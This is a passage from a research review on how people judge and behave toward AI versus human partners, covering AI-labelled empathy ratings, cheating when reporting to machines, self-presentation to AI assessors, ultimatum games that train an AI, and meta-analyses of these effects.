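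In both medical studies, readers who saw the AI label did not mark the text down on everything. In particular, they did not rate it as harder to understand, which suggests that they were not simply reacting to a dislike of AI. Attitudes to AI do seem to matter, though. Reis and colleagues found that, among people who saw the AI label, those with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings. Those people may be generous about everything, since people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings overall in Festor and colleagues' experiments. According to the Korean course's summary, Yin and her colleagues tested more directly whether attitudes change the gap between the labels, and found that the AI label lowered ratings less among people who thought well of AI.

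Readers might also value sympathy less when it took nobody any effort, as when a chatbot writes a letter of condolence in seconds. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht tested part of this idea in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* by asking people how much effort had gone into replies correctly labelled as human or AI. In all four of their studies, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human. If so, a long and attentive reply would have seemed like hard work whoever wrote it.

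This makes it unlikely that people penalise AI because they think it made too little effort, but they may give it less credit for effort. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an empathy rating 1.00 point higher for a human's reply and 0.59 points higher for an AI's. Wenger and colleagues found the same pattern in their third study, but the difference was not significant in the fourth. Nobody varied effort experimentally, so people may also have inferred effort from how much they liked a reply. A better test would give everyone the same text and tell them, at random, that it took ten seconds or half an hour to write.

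Doubt about sincerity explains the results for sympathy better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel, care or invest in a relationship, and that these abilities make support effective. A reader who believes this can accept "You sound exhausted" from a chatbot, because it may be true, but has reason to discount "I feel for you", because she thinks nobody is feeling anything. Rubin and colleagues found that the gap between the labels came mainly from replies emphasising shared feeling and care, as this account predicts.

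Researchers can also change what people believe about an AI's motives without changing its words. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* mentions an experiment that told people an algorithm had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that stressing an AI's supportive motives can partly overcome aversion to it. Since a kinder description of the same machine can make a difference, dislike of machines is probably not the whole explanation.

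People trust a headline or an answer about colonoscopy less when it carries an AI label, and insincerity cannot explain this. Readers more likely doubt that anyone competent has checked the facts. The text itself cannot settle this doubt or the doubt about sincerity. A company could reduce doubts about facts by linking to sources that readers can check, but links cannot show that a chatbot cares.

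### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, describes "two dueling effects and a paradox". The effects are that people rate AI's wording more highly than human wording, but rate a response lower when it is labeled as AI. The paradox is that people prefer human empathy even when they rate AI's more highly.

Wenger and colleagues' four studies show this most directly. In the first, 152 people read 20 short scenes and imagined themselves in each. In one, they had gone to tell their father how much they cared about him, only to find that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. The later studies used similar choices:

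| | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1: imagined scenes, replies by research assistants** | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| **Study 2: the same with university students as participants** | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| **Study 3: replies by selected writers and crisis volunteers** | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| **Study 4: participants' own experiences** | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People can choose one source and rate the other higher because they choose before they read. In the fourth study, participants described six experiences and chose a source for each before seeing any replies. They had only the words "human" and "AI" to go on, so their general opinion of AI could determine their choice. When they rated a reply, they could also read its wording, which favoured the AI. In Yin and colleagues' terms, the choice reflects the 0.68 points that replies lose from the AI label but not the 0.57 they gain from the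 AI's wording.

People may also want something from a human that the main ratings did not cover, even if they rate an AI's reply higher. Wenger and colleagues asked separately how connected people felt to the writer and how authentic the reply seemed, and on these questions the AI replies did not reliably score higher than good human ones.

Participants in these studies rated only the replies they had asked for. Those who chose the AI for a particular scene may have expected it to help there, which would inflate its average rating. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues assigned replies at random and the AI's replies still made people feel more heard.

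The preference for humans was also modest. People chose the AI about four times in ten, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose it most of the time. In the first three studies, some may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity. Giving something up for a human reply would be a stronger sign of preference. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered at once.

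A company that only asked users to rate replies could conclude that they want sympathy from its chatbot, while a company that also let them choose between the chatbot and a human could conclude the opposite. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because ratings measure how good a reply seems once people have received it, and choices measure whom they want to hear from.

### Whether the penalty is fading

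People who use chatbots every day may stop thinking less of a reply because it comes from a chatbot. Ovsyannikova and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues both cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it. Festor and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with AI might explain why their label effects were so small.

Zhao's replication, reported in December 2025, used a newer model than the original study and found an effect that was no smaller, so it gives no sign that the effect is fading. But its participants were considerably older (a median age of 46.5, compared with a mean of 28.4), so they may have been less used to AI. Other studies from different years are even harder to compare because their labels differ in prominence. Festor and colleagues got a larger effect just by repeating the label and adding a picture.

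The gap could also close without people rating AI-labelled texts any higher. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them. Readers who recognise the usual template might not believe a label saying that a human wrote the text. Ratings under the human label would then fall towards those under the AI label, and the smaller gap could be mistaken for growing acceptance of AI. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show the same texts to new readers every year and track the ratings under each label separately.

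## Experiments with something at stake: lying to machines and choosing for a machine that learns

The readers who rated sympathetic messages had nothing to gain from their answers. When money or a job depends on an answer, people have a reason to distort it, and their beliefs about who receives it may affect how much they do.

### Ten coin tosses in Zurich

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had students in Zurich each toss a coin ten times in private, usually at home. Students earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every winning toss they reported, and a table showed in advance whether heads or tails would win each time. A student who lied about every losing toss could collect 20 francs with no risk of getting caught.

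The researchers could estimate how much a whole group had lied, but not whether a particular person who reported nine wins had lied or been lucky. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 tosses between them and report 600 wins. About 500 of the tosses will really have won, so people must have misreported about 100 of the 500 losing ones, a cheating rate of 20%. In general, if p is the share of all tosses reported as wins and m is the share of losing tosses misreported as wins, then p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1. The formula assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss.

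The researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of reporting their results. Some called the experimenter on Skype without video, and others typed their results to the experimenter in a Skype chat. A third group filled in a web form. A fourth called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters asking for the results. The first round, in 2013, had 257 students, and the second, a year later, had 211.

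| | Wins reported, 2013 | Wins reported, 2014 | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoke to the experimenter** | 53.5% | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| **Typed to the experimenter** | 55.9% | – | 11.8% |
| **Spoke to a recorded voice** | – | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| **Typed into a web form** | 62.0% | 61.3% | 23.4% |

Students misreported about three times as many losing tosses on the web form as when speaking to the experimenter. Whether they spoke or typed made little difference. The call and the form each produced nearly the same results in both years, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

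Participants cheated on 9% of losing tosses with a person and 22% with a machine. A University of Michigan article about the research wrongly gives these figures as shares of participants. The gap between the call and the recorded voice was 6.1 percentage points, or only about 1.20 francs for the average student. The paper's confidence intervals imply an effect size (d) of about 0.36.

The researchers didn't mislead students about whether they were reporting to a person or a recording, so students' beliefs about their partner changed along with the actual partner. But the actual partner had little chance to influence anyone. The experimenter and the recording asked the same questions, students only had to answer "heads" or "tails", and they knew there would be no follow-up questions. The experimenters also knew every student's name under both reporting methods. A live listener could still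 have coughed or hesitated at the ninth win, and some students may have dreaded that.

The size of the lies suggests why people cheated more with a machine. By luck alone, 5.5% of people would get eight or more wins. In the two groups that reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% in the two that reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were also more common than expected by luck, but about equally common whether students reported to a person or a machine. Students seem to have told small, plausible lies to both, but suspicious ones mostly to the machine. This pattern fits a fear of looking dishonest better than a fear of losing the payment, especially since students who disliked risk cheated no less than the others.

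Maréchal and colleagues also described the experiment to 156 people online and asked them to imagine taking part. They expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recording, by about 1.5 standard deviations, though seeing both situations probably exaggerated the contrast. People apparently also expect others to lie to machines more than they actually do, since this group guessed that students would report 7.3 wins to the recording and 5.9 to the person, when the real averages were about 6.0 and 5.4.

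The recorded voice made students no more honest than a silent web form did. On the social-actors view, a human voice should have triggered the habits people have with one another. Blascovich's threshold model fits this result better, because a recording that asks ten fixed questions is a crude partner. Under that model, a fluent voice assistant could still do more to keep people honest.

Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and by Conrads and Lotz (2015), that found no significant difference in honesty between reporting by telephone and by computer. They object that these studies replaced the human with a machine and speech with text at the same time. But their own comparison of the call with the web form also changed both and found a large difference, so the objection does not explain why the results disagree.

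A machine may also discourage cheating if it seems to notice what people are doing. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or animated figure that signalled awareness but could not intervene than they did alone. In a 2015 study that Maréchal and colleagues cite, a humanlike robot observer reduced cheating about as much as a human observer. The form and the recording in Zurich gave no sign of noticing what people did.

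### The same relief can release truths and lies

Less fear of judgment may explain both the greater cheating in Zurich and the greater candour in some of the interviews and surveys. If a clinic's program asks the man who drinks a bottle of wine every evening about alcohol, he risks only embarrassment by telling the truth, so he is more likely to tell it when he thinks nobody is judging him. If a life insurer's program asks, the truth raises his premium, and he is more likely to lie without the unease he might have felt about lying to a person.

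This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from separate experiments. Gratch and colleagues measured fear of judgment but not lying. Maréchal and colleagues estimated lying, but they measured concern about the experimenter's opinion only in people who imagined taking part. Still, an insurer can't infer from a hospital's success with automated questions about drug use that customers will make honest claims to a chatbot.

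Dishonest people also seem to prefer reporting to a machine. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new students toss a coin ten times and report the results on a web form. The students then tossed ten more times and chose whether to report by calling the experimenter or by using the form again. They split almost evenly, but students were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in the first round. Some of those wins were real luck, so they measure dishonesty imperfectly, and the true link is probably stronger.

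Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer customers both channels and audit those who avoid speaking to a person. Companies would then also audit many honest people who just dislike the telephone. The finding matters to researchers too, because when people choose their own partner, those who choose the machine may already have been less honest.

### Applicants assessed by an AI

People have more reason to make a good impression on a machine that decides whether they get a job than on one that only records their answers, as the machines in Zurich did. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human to. Participants did not converse with either assessor, so the differences are label effects.

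In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82, d = 0.43). They also believed much more strongly that the assessor would value analytical qualities over intuitive ones (d = 1.23).

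Goergen and colleagues then tested whether this belief caused the change. In two large experiments, people ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranking helped decide whether they could join a pool of research participants. People who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking placed the analytical qualities higher than people who expected a human did. Another group also expected an algorithm, but first wrote down why their assumptions about its strengths might be wrong. Their rankings were about as analytical as those of people who expected a human. In the second experiment, some participants instead wrote about why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition. They ranked the analytical qualities slightly lower than people who expected a human did.

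This is good evidence that people were adapting to what they thought the assessor wanted. A general discomfort with machines would not disappear, let alone reverse, after people spent a few minutes thinking about what the machine might favor. People's attitudes to AI and knowledge of it also did not reliably change the effect.

Applicants may show themselves less accurately to an AI than to a human. In another study, some participants were given no assessor to keep in mind when they described how they approached tasks. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. If 5.42 is close to the truth, people exaggerated how analytical they were to both assessors, but more than twice as much to the AI. In exploratory analyses, participants also presented themselves to the AI as less creative, less willing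 to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social questions.

Such changes could affect who gets hired. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of people would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This figure probably overstates the effect of the label, because people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently from week to week, and some would cross the cutoff even with the same assessor. A fairer estimate would subtract the percentage who would get the job only under human assessment.

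The effect was smaller with real job seekers. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing website Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human. The 278 applicants described themselves as somewhat more analytical to the AI than to the human (d = 0.25). The application form told them to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which invited them to adapt their answers. Many applicants may adapt even when they haven't been told that an AI is assessing them. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a company's game-based assessment, most suspected that an algorithm was involved, although the company had not told them. Those with stronger suspicions said they had adjusted their behaviour more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.12).

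Some employers say that an AI screens applicants but a human makes the final decision. Participants who read this ranked the analytical qualities higher than participants who expected only a human did, but lower than participants who expected only an AI did. Involving a human made a difference here, unlike involving a physician in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, perhaps because the human made the final decision.

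These results limit the conclusions we can draw from the interviews by Gratch and colleagues, in which people who believed the interviewer was a computer scored lower on impression management. That interviewer controlled nothing the participants wanted. When a machine does control something people want, they try to impress it, and they rely on their own ideas about what machines like.

### The ultimatum game

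Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1 rather than get nothing. In practice, people often reject offers below about 30% of the total, giving up money to punish a greedy proposer.

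Punishing a computer makes less sense than punishing a human, and most earlier experiments found that people accepted unfair offers more often from computers. More recent results vary. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people who thought they were playing against an AI made more economically rational choices, which the paper links to a belief that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in five types of game, people facing an AI's decisions made choices that lowered the payoffs.

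Rejecting a computer's offer does have a purpose if the computer learns from it. If people refuse $2 from an AI proposer, it may offer more next time. The responder is then partly choosing what the machine will offer people in future.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people act on this. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. An icon showed whether each offer supposedly came from an AI or from another participant. About half read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was training an AI on every round. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than people who had heard nothing about training. The test statistics imply a d of about 0.36.

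These participants may have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would later make them better ones. To test this, a second experiment added a group who read that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more than people who had heard nothing about training (d between 0.6 and 0.7). The added group may still have hoped for something in return, as Treiman and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who trains an AI to be fair to strangers might expect the strangers to do the same for them.

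Whether the offer supposedly came from an AI or a human made no reliable difference in either experiment. Treiman and colleagues suggest that a plain outline of a person was too weak a cue to provoke the anger that a real greedy partner would. If so, the result is weak evidence about how people treat human and machine partners in general. But the experiments do show that people's beliefs about what happens to their choices afterwards can matter even when the supposed partner makes no difference.

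### What fairness cost, and how long it lasted

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports similar results from a larger set of experiments. There were five, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers whether or not they could benefit from the training.

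Seeking fairness cost people a few cents in the two experiments published in 2023, not the "few bucks" WashU mentions. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid people 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. In other research, people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher, so they might also do less to train an AI if it cost them a day's pay.

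The webcam picture in the 2023 experiments also makes the results harder to interpret. It signaled that the AI was learning, but it may also have made people feel watched, and people who feel watched may want to be seen standing up for fairness. Showing everyone the picture but telling only some of them about the training would have removed this difference between the groups.

In the 2024 experiments, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers when they came back for another session, even though they knew their choices would no longer train an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. That may be right, but one short session of a game seems little time to form a habit (the 2023 sessions took six minutes). People might simply have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or decided the first time that low offers should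 be rejected. Whichever explanation is right, asking people to train an AI changed how they behaved afterwards, so a company could not recover their ordinary preferences just by telling them that training had ended.

### Intuition against deliberation

In the first experiments, fairness and self-interest favored the same choices for anyone who expected to face the AI later. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) made the two conflict by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants trained an AI *responder*, to which they or other people would later make proposals.

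Suppose a participant accepts $2 out of $10, and the AI learns to accept such offers too. When the participant later proposes a division to the AI, he can offer it $2 and keep $8. Accepting unfair offers therefore gives him more money now and later. If he rejects them, he loses money now and trains the AI to reject his own low offers.

People who believed they were training the AI still rejected unfair offers, so they were probably not trying mainly to increase their own earnings. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The choices alone cannot establish that, because someone could think carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal. Other participants may not have worked out how accepting $2 now would help them later.

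The difference between what people want for themselves and what they want a machine to learn also matters for preference data. Someone who enjoys flattery might choose a flattering reply for herself but rate it lower if she thinks her choice will teach a chatbot to flatter everyone. Both choices are honest, but they would train reward models to reward different behaviour.

### Who reads how the data will be used

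The first experiments made it hard for participants to miss that they were training an AI, but users of a real service may learn this from a notice that they click past. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied what happens when people can skip such a notice.

In the first experiment, people again decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game. The researchers varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

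The second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations. People spent a similar amount of time reading each, and their behaviour changed to a similar degree. Companies therefore cannot assume that lengthening a notice will increase its effect or that shortening it will remove the effect.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that informing users changes the data only when users engage with the information. But people decided for themselves whether to read it, so those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. Someone who takes the trouble to find out how an AI will use her choices may also dislike unfairness, and might have rejected the $2 without reading anything.

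The behaviour of the people who did not read about the training offers a clue to whether reading changed behaviour or fairness-minded people were more likely to read. Suppose a quarter of all participants are fairness-minded and would reject 70% of unfair offers whether or not they read, while the rest would reject 50%. A group that knows nothing about the training includes both kinds of people and rejects 55% on average. If exactly the fairness-minded quarter reads in the group given the option, the non-readers reject 50%, five percentage points less than the uninformed group. If instead reading changed behaviour and the readers were otherwise ordinary people, the non-readers would also reject 55%.

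Treiman and colleagues found that the two groups behaved similarly, which favours the view that reading changes people. But this support is weak, because an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss a gap of five points. Researchers could instead compare everyone who had the option to read with everyone who lacked it, since chance decides who gets the option. If reading caused the whole 20-point difference in this example, the group with the option would reject only five points more on average, because three-quarters of them ignore the information. Researchers need about 16 times as many people to detect an effect a quarter the size.

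The earlier experiments are better evidence that information can change behaviour, because the researchers decided at random who learned about the training. Both explanations are probably partly right, in that the information affects people who take it in, and people who already care about fairness or AI are more likely to take it in.

Under either explanation, a company that collects data from its users has the same practical problem. Some users have thought about what they are teaching the AI and others have not, and the two groups choose differently. The company cannot tell their choices apart unless it records who read the notice.

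### Withholding work from training

The people in the ultimatum game gave up money to teach an AI. Other people would rather teach an AI nothing, or teach it something harmful. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Workers have a different motive, because an AI trained on their work might replace them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 American employees a short video about what AI could do at work. A randomly chosen group saw a version that also explained that companies could train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. Among people with useful work information in private messages or in their own AI prompts, those who saw this version were about 6% less willing to share it with their employer.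 They were also more inclined to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented.

Most of these answers were about what people would do, which may differ from what they do when a manager asks. The researchers came closer to a real decision when they asked participants, many of whom earned extra money by answering surveys, whether an AI that answers surveys could learn from their responses. Those who had seen the version about training were less willing to agree, and they wanted more money to take part in a future survey designed to train such an AI.

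Cullen and colleagues explain this with an economic model. An employee who shows how she handles difficult customers makes herself more productive this year, but an AI that learns from her gives the company an alternative to employing her next year, so she has a reason to hold something back. She would have less reason to do so if she owned her data and could sell it, and 70% of the workers asked about such a policy supported it. In the model, however, each worker's sale makes it easier for the company to do without the others, so individual ownership can leave all of them worse off. Collective ownership avoids this problem because the company cannot use anyone's data until it reaches an agreement with everyone.

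Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study by Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and colleagues of how AI training affects people's willingness to share their work online. The researchers looked at Unsplash, a website where photographers offer their pictures for free, which released a set of 25,000 pictures for AI training in 2020. Photographers whose work was in the set left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded new pictures more slowly. Unlike the surveys and games, the study tracked real behaviour over a long period. But the researchers did not randomly choose whose pictures went into the set, so those photographers may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how long they stayed.

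A guide to "data strikes" on the blog nickmvincent advises users to opt out of training by default, and to opt in only if they benefit directly or if companies do much more to earn their cooperation. A company can check the data it receives for signs of sabotage like that of Tay, but it can't check data that users withhold. If the people who object most to flattery or unfairness are also the most likely to opt out, a model will learn mainly from people who mind these things less.

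## Pooled analyses: which responses differ and which do not

Most experiments on partner belief use one kind of machine, one task and at most a few hundred people, so the set-up or chance can affect the result as much as the belief does. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments by converting each result into a standardised effect size and averaging these, giving more weight to more precise estimates, which usually come from larger studies.

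The average can mislead when the studies differ by more than chance. Suppose people like a machine tutor as much as a human one, but like a machine waiter 0.8 standard deviations less than a human one. Pooling equal numbers of studies on tutors and waiters would give an average of −0.4, which is wrong for both. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. They measure it with I², the percentage of the variation between results that reflects true differences rather than sampling error. About 25% counts as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and estimates its mean.

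### Partners matched on performance

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024 and screened 11,456 records. They kept 162 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with a partner they believed to be a human or a machine, and in which both kinds of partner performed the task equally well. Of these, 146 supplied 468 effect sizes. Zhou and colleagues sorted people's responses into 23 types and pooled each type separately. The table shows six of these types. Negative values mean that people showed less of the response towards a machine.

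| | Pooled effect (g) | 95% interval | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial behaviour** | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| **Moral engagement** | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| **Perceived competence** | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| **Perceived likeability** | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 | 88% |
| **Behavioural trust** | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| **Self-disclosure** | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 | 45% |

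Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum, and adapting to a partner's perspective in a joint task. Moral engagement includes moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. The pooled effect for moral engagement is close to the difference in cheating between the recorded voice and the live experimenter in Zurich (d of about 0.36). People may be less generous to a program partly because it has no use for money. In games where the partner's moves affected a player's earnings, people made similar choices against either kind of partner (−0.09, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01).

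The two largest behavioural effects were also the least protected against publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more readily than non-significant ones. Zhou and colleagues tested for this bias only for responses with at least ten studies, and they did not search for unpublished work. The true gap in prosocial behaviour may therefore be smaller than 0.65, though publication bias seems unlikely to explain all of it.

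Likeability varied most among the six. The published figures imply that the true effects average −0.35, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. If they follow a bell curve, people would like the machine *more* in about one setting in five.

### When the machine looks different

Zhou and colleagues required the partners to perform equally well but allowed their voices and appearances to differ, because experimenters often use these to make a partner's stated identity believable. Some participants therefore compared a person with a robot that didn't look human. The likeability penalty was −0.54 in the 17 studies where appearances differed and −0.06 in the 11 where they matched, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.15 for the matched studies. The competence penalty was also smaller when appearances matched, at −0.17 compared with −0.61. The studies with matched appearances come closer to isolating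 the effect of what participants believe about their partner, so the −0.35 in the table is a poor estimate of a label effect.

The studies with matched appearances may have differed in other ways. People rated machines as much less likeable than humans in games (−0.83) and service encounters (−0.59), but there was no reliable difference in conversations (−0.13) or lessons (0.10). If experimenters matched appearances mostly in conversations, the type of task could explain part of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues had too few studies to examine several such factors at once.

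A meta-analysis of virtual reality experiments suggests that just believing a partner is a machine lowers people's opinion of it somewhat. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 studies, with 911 participants, that compared how people responded to virtual figures they thought were controlled by a person or by a computer. People evaluated the supposedly human-controlled figures more favourably (g = 0.30) and had a stronger sense of being with a real social partner (g = 0.65). The estimate for evaluations is imprecise (p = 0.024), so a true difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in favour of the human would fit both these results and Zhou and colleagues' matched studies.

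Felnhofer and colleagues found no effect on behaviour. They conclude that belief changes deliberate responses and not automatic ones, as Blascovich's threshold model predicts. But the studies averaged about 46 people each, so they could have missed some effects on behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' results fit the model only in part, because sharing money, which is deliberate but also a behaviour, showed one of the largest differences.

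### Imagined and live encounters

In some studies, participants read about an encounter, such as a customer asking a hotel's chatbot for help, and imagine being the customer. Zhou and colleagues compared these studies with live ones on what they call relational qualities, which cover rapport, empathy, responsiveness and commitment to a customer's needs. In the five studies of imagined encounters, people rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans. In the twelve live studies, people rated machines 0.08 standard deviations higher, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.23.

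People who have just talked to a chatbot can judge its answers, while people who only imagine one have little to go on besides what the word "chatbot" brings to mind. Similarly, people who only imagined the coin-toss experiment in Zurich overestimated how much more students would cheat with a recording than with a person.

Machines were rated most clearly below humans on commitment to the customer's needs (−0.87, from three studies), whereas the differences for empathy (−0.22) and rapport (0.17) were not statistically significant. If those three studies mostly used imagined encounters, the gap between imagined and live encounters could partly reflect which qualities the researchers asked about. These results do not show that people find machines unempathic only when they imagine the encounter.

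Newer experiments also show that a real exchange does not always remove the effect of a label. People who received a reply to their own troubles still rated it lower when it was labeled as AI. Kleinert and colleagues found that students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. Zhou and colleagues' search covered generative AI, but no study of it met their criteria.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a larger analysis, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which supports the general point about realism. They also shrank over the years, especially for judgments of performance and competence, where the aversion was close to zero in the most recent studies. This trend may not extend to sympathy, where readers mainly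 doubt a machine's sincerity.

### What customers think and what they do

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 experiments on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Only 29.7% of the experiments involved real interactions. They report results as correlations (r), which convert to standardised differences (d) with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

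Customers rated machines as less humanlike (r = −0.38, or d = −0.82), less warm (d = −0.47) and less competent (d = −0.27) than human staff. Robots accounted for most of the difference in warmth, which for chatbots was only about −0.11 and not statistically significant. Average differences in behaviour, such as choosing a service or buying from it, were close to zero.

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers are sceptical of machines but "choose or buy from them as if they were interacting" with people. For chatbots, this conclusion rests on only eight of the 261 effect sizes. Seven of these concern behaviour towards the company, and their pooled estimate is uncertain by roughly half a standard deviation in either direction, so the data cannot show that customers treat a chatbot like a human salesperson.

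A real effect on behaviour could also be too small to detect. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, treats humanlikeness, warmth and competence as initial reactions that shape customers' later behaviour. Suppose people rate a machine 0.4 standard deviations lower in warmth than a human, warmth has a correlation of 0.3 with buying, and the machine affects sales in no other way. Sales would then fall by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations, which Gelbrich and colleagues' estimates do not exclude.

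Machines did comparatively well in two situations. The penalty for all three kinds of machine was smaller when the outcome was unfavourable, such as a refused loan, perhaps because people take a refusal from a machine less personally. In contests and other encounters between opponents, Zhou and colleagues found that people were *more* satisfied with a machine partner than with a human one (0.49).

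The other case is embarrassment, where Gelbrich and colleagues' statistical model predicts that customers respond better to a chatbot than to a person (r = 0.28, or d of about 0.6). This fits the evaluation-concern account, though the outcomes were customer responses in general, not admissions of anything embarrassing. Robots and algorithms had no such advantage. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that customers may still feel exposed with a robot because it is in the same physical space as bystanders.

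These analyses are not independent. Gelbrich and colleagues searched the reference lists of earlier meta-analyses for studies, including the one by Zehnle and colleagues, so both sets of results probably include some of the same experiments.

### A single score for social influence

An older meta-analysis, *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015), appears to contradict the finding of no difference in trust. It found that virtual figures controlled by people had more social influence than those controlled by computers. *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Nowak and Fox, 2018), summarising this result, reports that figures were more persuasive when a human really controlled them, and also when people merely believed that a human did.

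Zhou and colleagues object that this analysis combined perceptions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions into one measure of influence. Their own 23 pooled effects include large deficits for machine partners in generosity and perceived agency, but differences near zero in trust and self-disclosure. A simple average of these effects, about −0.20, hides that variation and looks like a general advantage for humans.

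This may not resolve the whole disagreement. If humans are more persuasive, people should follow their advice more. But Zhou and colleagues found no difference (−0.004, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09) in a category they call social alignment, which combines advice-taking with behaviors such as copying a partner's movements. Either the extra influence Fox and colleagues found was mostly on what people thought and felt about the figures, or it has faded, or it applies to advice but disappears when advice is pooled with other behaviors.

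### What a zero for self-disclosure means

Zhou and colleagues' estimate for self-disclosure is 0.03, based on 21 effect sizes from nine studies, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.21. People could on average slightly prefer confiding in humans, or they could disclose more to machines, by about as much as computers increased disclosure over paper forms in the older survey experiments (0.20).

Zhou and colleagues call the evidence for no difference strong because their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favours no difference by about 11 to 1. The rival hypothesis gave a 50% chance to an effect larger than 0.71 in either direction. Results near zero are therefore strong evidence against that hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

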